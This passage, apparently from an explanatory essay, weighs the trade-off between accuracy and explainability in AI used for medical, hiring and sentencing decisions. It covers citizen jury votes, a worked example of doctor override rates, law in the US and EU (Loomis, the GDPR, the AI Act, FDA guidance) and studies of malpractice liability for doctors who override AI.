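| Decision | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
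| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offering offenders rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors who chose accuracy for the medical decisions talked about saving lives, wasting fewer kidneys and freeing up doctors' time. They also noted that doctors rarely explain how they diagnosed a stroke. For decisions about job applicants and offenders, they wanted explanations so that those affected could learn what to change and humans could spot bias in the data. Some replied that human decisions are biased too, and that AI might correct this.

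The kidney vote conflicts with the view that rationing requires transparency. One group of jurors said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." That is true for the patient who gets the kidney, but the patients who don't have more reason to ask why. One juror worried that the system would favour people who were already healthier, because hospitals have few records of transplants in the sickest patients.

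The votes don't show how people would choose between real models. The jurors had to give up 20 percentage points of accuracy for a full explanation. On structured data, interpretable and black-box models usually differ by a few points at most, and Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. In the rehabilitation case, 15 of the 36 jurors accepted five times as many errors in return for a full explanation, so more of them might have accepted a smaller loss of accuracy. That case was about a chance to avoid prosecution, and jurors might feel differently about bail. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that the choice of speakers may also have biased the votes. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supports stroke patients, but in the other cases they heard from people who would use the systems, not from job applicants or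 offenders.

Doctors may want explanations more than patients do. In a survey that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but they weren't asked to give up accuracy for it. The juries' result is still a good reason not to write one rule for every use of AI, and van der Veer and colleagues recommend separate rules for different fields.

### The price of two points

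Suppose a hospital can choose between a black box that is right about 90% of patients and a readable model that is right about 88%. Over 1,000 patients, the readable model makes 20 more errors. Whether patients are worse off depends on how many errors doctors catch and how many correct predictions they wrongly reject. If a is the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that doctors correct and w the share of its correct predictions that they wrongly override, the share of patients with a wrong final decision is

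(1 − a)(1 − c) + aw

The figures below are invented.

| Model | Errors caught | Correct predictions overridden | Wrong final decisions per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black box | 10% | 2% | 90 + 18 = 108 |
| Readable model | 30% | 2% | 84 + 18 = 102 |
| Readable model, with more needless overrides | 30% | 4% | 84 + 35 = 119 |

If needless overrides stay at 2%, doctors have to catch about 25% of the readable model's errors to make up for the two-point gap in accuracy. That is a lot to expect, given the mixed results of the trials with explanations. The last row shows that a small rise in needless overrides cancels a large improvement in catching errors, because there are far more correct predictions than wrong ones.

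The readable model is more likely to be the better choice if specialists catch its errors before the hospital adopts it. Suppose they find and fix a pattern that would have wrongly sent home eight people with asthma out of every 1,000 patients. If the black box has the same fault and nobody notices, the hospital is choosing between those eight errors and the readable model's 20 extra ones. The readable model is better if wrongly sending home an asthma patient is more than two and a half times as bad as one of its extra errors, which seems likely if most of those are minor. But if specialists could also fix the fault in the black box, the hospital should choose the black box because it is two percentage points more accurate.

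### What the law requires

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores calculated by a secret formula when sentencing. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a formula he wasn't allowed to see. The court upheld his sentence, partly because he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the scores. It also ruled that a score must not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

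The court also required every COMPAS report to carry a written warning that the formula is secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The warning gives judges reasons to doubt a score but no way to work out how far to adjust it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had struggled to understand how COMPAS works. The requirement for independent reasons protects the defendant's right to a justification, but a judge can write those reasons after deciding on the basis of the score.

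According to the Information Commissioner's Office, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law permits such decisions, people can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this includes an explanation of a particular decision. Van der Veer and colleagues noted in 2021 that the GDPR explicitly mentions such an explanation only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage.

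Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have since strengthened these rights. In the first, a bank had refused a loan using a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held in 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital can't avoid Article 22 by having a doctor sign whatever the model recommends. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the information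 and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

That kind of counterfactual explanation confused American judges in the study by Yacoby and colleagues. It may be more useful to a customer who wants to know what to change than to a judge who has to decide a case. The GDPR doesn't cover criminal courts and police when they handle data for criminal cases. A separate EU directive does, and it requires national laws to provide at least a right to human intervention when a decision is fully automated.

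The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that help judges apply the law to facts. Article 13 requires developers to give users instructions that state a system's accuracy and limits and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. Article 14 requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for over-reliance, and override them. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers listed uses, including those in courts and emergency triage, but does not cover most diagnostic devices.

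The Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, to as late as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the definition of "high-risk", which the proposal would also postpone. Courts and hospitals can find the current dates in the latest text of Article 113.

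In the United States, software that helps doctors make decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises developers to describe the software's inputs, logic, underlying data and test results. Products that analyse medical images can't use the exemption, however well the developer explains the software. Makers of software that doesn't qualify for the exemption can still apply for clearance as a device, and Babic and colleagues note that many cleared devices are black boxes.

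The table shows what kind of account each rule calls for.

| Rule | One decision | The whole model | Particular kinds of case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Loomis* | The judge's own reasons | A warning that the formula is secret | Warnings about minority offenders and local validation |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, if automated | No full formula | No |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Help with interpreting results | Accuracy and limits | Performance for specific groups, where appropriate |
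| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Only the system's role | No |
| FDA guidance | The basis for a recommendation | Logic and testing | Partly, through the patients in the data |

Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted doctors and judges to have a description of how a model treats each group of people. Article 13 comes closest to requiring this, but it requires the system's error rate for a group rather than a description of how the system treats that group. The information also goes to the hospital or court, so a patient or defendant may never see it.

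### Juries and doctors who override AI

The right to override a model is less useful if doctors are afraid to exercise it. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) describes experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. In the main study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and another who had missed signs of lung cancer.

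Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that just over 56% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case when no AI was involved. Half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% did when the AI had found it. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI makes mistakes. For example, when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient dropped from half to a third if participants knew how often the AI wrongly clears a scan.

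Lawsuits give a distorted picture of how doctors override AI. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a bleed. It finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 others. A radiologist who dismisses all 98 false alarms but also dismisses one real bleed has handled 115 of the 116 flags correctly. Only the missed bleed ends up in court, where jurors see a doctor who dismissed a correct flag. Knowing that 84% of the AI's flags are false would help them judge whether the doctor was careless. If most false alarms came from patients with old surgical scars, and this patient had one, the percentage of false flags among such patients would help even more.

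Fear of a lawsuit may lead radiologists to order scans they think unnecessary, and Bernstein worries about the cost and the anxiety for patients. In a follow-up by the same group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about the missed brain bleed. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. However, radiologists may not have time to read every scan twice, and AJMC (2026) notes that the study doesn't show whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses something. Both studies used short written cases, so the percentages may differ in real trials with lawyers and expert witnesses.

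Treatment decisions show a similar but weaker pattern. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed a patient. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than lay juries. The AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one, and participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The American participants gave these average ratings:

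| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, a doctor who went against the AI was rated 0.42 points lower. Standard care also gave some protection, so a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose was rated about the same as one who accepted the advice. In all three groups, a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose was rated lower than one who followed it. The German physicians rated rejecting this advice 5.31 and following it 6.03.

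*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients. The association also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limits and performance data. Disclosure would do more to help doctors override the AI than a shield that covers only those who follow it, because such a shield would add to the pressure to agree. If German doctors follow a model nearly every time because they fear what a court's expert will think, they are drawing strongly on its output, which is what made SCHUFA's score an automated decision under European law.
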